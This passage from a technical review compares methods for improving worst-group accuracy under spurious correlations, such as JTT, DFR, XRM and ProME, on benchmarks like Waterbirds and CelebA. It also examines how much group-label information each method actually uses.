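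U-MNIST shows the same weakness when a subclass is merely rare. Ordinary training got 93.9% of the 8s right, so it misclassified few of them. JTT reached 92.2% and Correct-n-Contrast 92.8%, while GEORGE reached 95.7% without subclass labels. NCT sent 71% of the 8s to its hard branch but still classified only 93.7% correctly, so isolating a subclass does not always improve accuracy on it.

An error set can contain several hidden subclasses, and those with more misclassified images get more of the added weight. Suppose a network misclassifies half of the images in each of two subclasses, one with 200 images and the other with 20. The error set then contains 100 images from the first and 10 from the second, and JTT repeats them all equally often. Group DRO on separate clusters could give the smaller subclass more weight.

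This matters less when all the subclasses fail for the same reason, such as the unusual colours in the five-class digit benchmark. JTT reached 74.5% on the worst group there and Correct-n-Contrast 77.4%, close to GEORGE's 76.4%.

Finally, the feature a network learns first may be the right one. Pezeshki and colleagues made coloured digits whose shape and colour both predicted the label, then varied which one still predicted it in testing. The table gives average test accuracy.

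| Stronger clue in training | Reliable clue in testing | Ordinary training | XRM with group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Shape | 37% | 71% |
| Colour | Colour | 85% | 57% |
| Shape | Shape | 67% | 82% |
| Shape | Colour | 75% | 40% |

The first two rows have indistinguishable training data, as do the last two, so no algorithm could determine from these data alone whether to ignore the colour. The same problem arises with medical images. A chest drain is a misleading sign of a collapsed lung, but metalwork on a limb x-ray is a genuine reason to call the image abnormal, and both are easy to see. Someone who knows the task has to decide which easy features are legitimate.

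### Retraining the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have features that describe the bird. Polina Kirichenko, Pavel Izmailov and Andrew Gordon Wilson used this idea in 2022 in deep feature reweighting (DFR). DFR trains a network on average loss, freezes everything except the last layer, and fits a new last layer on held-out images with equal numbers from every group. Refitting the last layer takes little computation, but developers need to know which group each held-out image belongs to.

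Later studies reported that retraining the last layer helped even when the held-out images were as unbalanced as the training set. Hill and colleagues looked for an explanation in December 2025. They found no sign of neural collapse, then tested whether retraining improves accuracy on the worst group by moving the decision boundary further from the nearest images. On Waterbirds, this distance correlated only weakly with group accuracy, at below 0.3. Even after ten times the usual number of steps, the last layer had not reached the solution that maximises the distance.

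They then varied the size of the rare groups from 5% to 100% of the size of the common ones, separately for the training and held-out sets, while keeping the total number of images in each stage constant. Retraining helped substantially only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set, and it did harm when the held-out set was less balanced.

The earlier successes had a hidden source of balance. One method had used half of the better-balanced Waterbirds validation set. Another, automatic feature reweighting (AFR), gives each held-out image a weight proportional to

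β_y × exp(−γ*p*),

where *p* is the probability the first network gives the correct class, β_y corrects for class size and γ is a setting. With γ = 4, an image with *p* = 0.1 counts about 25 times as much as one from the same class with *p* = 0.9. AFR therefore balances the groups through the network's errors, much like JTT, and has the same trouble with wrong labels.

Using images the network was not trained on matters most when a group is tiny. *ProME* compared fitting the last layer on group-balanced images from the training set with fitting it on group-balanced images from the validation set. On Waterbirds, where the smallest training group has 56 images, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with training images and 92.5% with validation images. On CelebA, where the smallest training group has 1,387 images, the figures were 87.6% and 89.4%.

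### Comparing methods by the labels they use

JTT trains without group labels, but Liu and colleagues used group labels on the validation set to choose its settings. When they chose settings by average accuracy, which doesn't require group labels, worst-group accuracy fell from 86.7% to 62.5% on Waterbirds and from 81.1% to 40.6% on CelebA, about the level of ordinary training.

A small labelled set can be enough. JTT still reached 86.9% with 119 images, a tenth of the Waterbirds validation set, though it fell to 76.0% with half that number. But someone has to know what the hidden subclasses are before labelling any images, and GEORGE was designed for cases where nobody does.

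Two methods from 2026 show why claims about label use need checking. *Dual-Branch Cross-Projection Debiasing through Diffusion-based Disentanglement* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) introduced D2CP, which uses an image-generating model to break each image into separate "concepts". It selects the concepts that most strongly influence a simple classifier, treats them as spurious features, and trains with group DRO on the resulting groups. Zhao and colleagues list D2CP as using no group labels, but they chose checkpoints by worst-group accuracy on the validation set, which requires group labels.

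D2CP's results also can't be credited to its concepts alone, because it uses a different network design (a vision transformer) and adds XRM's groups to its own. On CelebA, group DRO reached 84.4% with the concept groups and 84.6% with XRM's groups, compared with 91.8% for the full method. The concepts correctly identified the gender of only about half of the blond men in the training set.

*ProME* (August 2026) uses validation labels more heavily. It measures how much closer each training image's features are to the average for its own class than to the average for the other class, then splits the training set at the median. A penalty discourages the network from performing differently on the two halves. The method then refits the last layer of several saved networks on the labelled validation images and keeps the best network. Diverse prototypical ensembles (2025) instead represent the hidden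 subclasses within each class with several typical feature vectors, called prototypes.

Splitting at the median cannot isolate a rare subclass. Only 240 of the 4,795 Waterbirds training images have a mismatched background, so they could make up at most 10% of one half. Retraining the last layer seems to account for most of the method's performance. Four versions of the first stage had worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds between 69.0% and 81.2%, but after last-layer retraining all four accuracies were between 90.3% and 91.6%. The version without the penalty did slightly better than the standard one.

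ProME raised average worst-group accuracy over three datasets from 83.9% to 87.0%, compared with other methods that fit a classifier on labelled validation data. About three quarters of the gain came from CivilComments, a collection of online comments. On the two image datasets, ProME averaged 91.2% and DFR 90.6%. This small difference is hard to interpret because the baseline results came from earlier papers that used their own procedures.

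The next table gives published worst-group accuracies in per cent, with the newest methods first. "Tuning" includes choosing checkpoints.

| Method | Group labels, training images | Group labels, validation images | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProME (August 2026) | no | fitting and tuning | 93.1 | 89.3 |
| NCT (June 2026) | no | no | 88.0 | 86.1 |
| D2CP (June 2026) | no | tuning | 90.8 | 91.8 |
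| ExMap (2024) | no | no | 92.5 | 84.4 |
| XRM with group DRO (2023) | no | no | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| AFR (2023) | no | tuning | 90.4 | 82.0 |
| DFR (2022) | no | fitting and tuning | 92.9 | 88.3 |
| Correct-n-Contrast (2022) | no | tuning | 88.5 | 88.8 |
| JTT (2021) | no | tuning | 86.7 | 81.1 |
| EIIL (2020) | no | tuning | 78.7 to 87.3 | 77.8 to 83.3 |
| GEORGE (2020) | no | no | 76.2 | 53.7 |
| Group DRO (2019) | yes | tuning | 90.7 | 89.3 |
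| Ordinary training | no | no | 63.3 | 40.3 |

The table gives a range for EIIL because three of the papers that compare it with their own methods list different results, up to 8.6 points apart on Waterbirds. So differences of two or three points between other rows may not be meaningful.

Among the methods that use no group labels, NCT, ExMap and XRM all did far better than GEORGE with its default features and came within about five points of group DRO. With BiT features, GEORGE was also competitive on CelebA, at 87.3%.

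### Results on other datasets

Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on seven datasets, including two text collections. On average, group DRO had a worst-group accuracy of 78.1% with XRM's groups and 70.1% with human labels. This lead comes from the coloured digits dataset, where human labels gave only 10.1% and XRM's groups gave 69.7%. Over the other six, the averages were 79.5% with XRM's groups, 80.1% with human labels and 66.4% with ordinary training. The gains varied widely, and XRM made no difference on ImagenetBG, which tests reliance on backgrounds.

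They also used XRM's groups to train networks on five image collections where the test images come from a new source, such as drawings instead of photographs. Accuracy on the hardest source was 1.3 to 4.8 points higher than with ordinary training. These gains are much smaller than those on Waterbirds or CelebA, though adapting to a new source is a different problem from recognising a rare subclass.

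The size of a gain also depends on how well ordinary training does. *Change is Hard*, a 2023 comparison of methods by Yuzhe Yang and colleagues, included MetaShift, a set of cat and dog photographs in which cats are mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) quotes the comparison's worst-group accuracies in per cent.

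| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 69.1 | 62.6 | 82.6 |
| Group DRO | 78.6 | 89.0 | 85.6 |

Group DRO raised worst-group accuracy by 26 points on CelebA but only 3 on MetaShift. Pezeshki and colleagues reported a much larger gain on MetaShift, from 64.2% with ordinary training to 77.5% with XRM. However, *Change is Hard* reported 82.6% with ordinary training, which is higher than both figures and about the same as D2CP's 82.2%. The papers may have used different versions of the dataset, but a weak baseline could also explain much of XRM's reported gain.

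Methods that scored well on the usual benchmarks did not always score well on other datasets. Park and colleagues compared their own method with two others that use group labels, PDE and ElRep. The published worst-group accuracies of PDE and ElRep were about 89% to 91% on Waterbirds and CelebA. On MetaShift, PDE reached only 78.1% and ElRep 72.1%, both lower than ordinary training.
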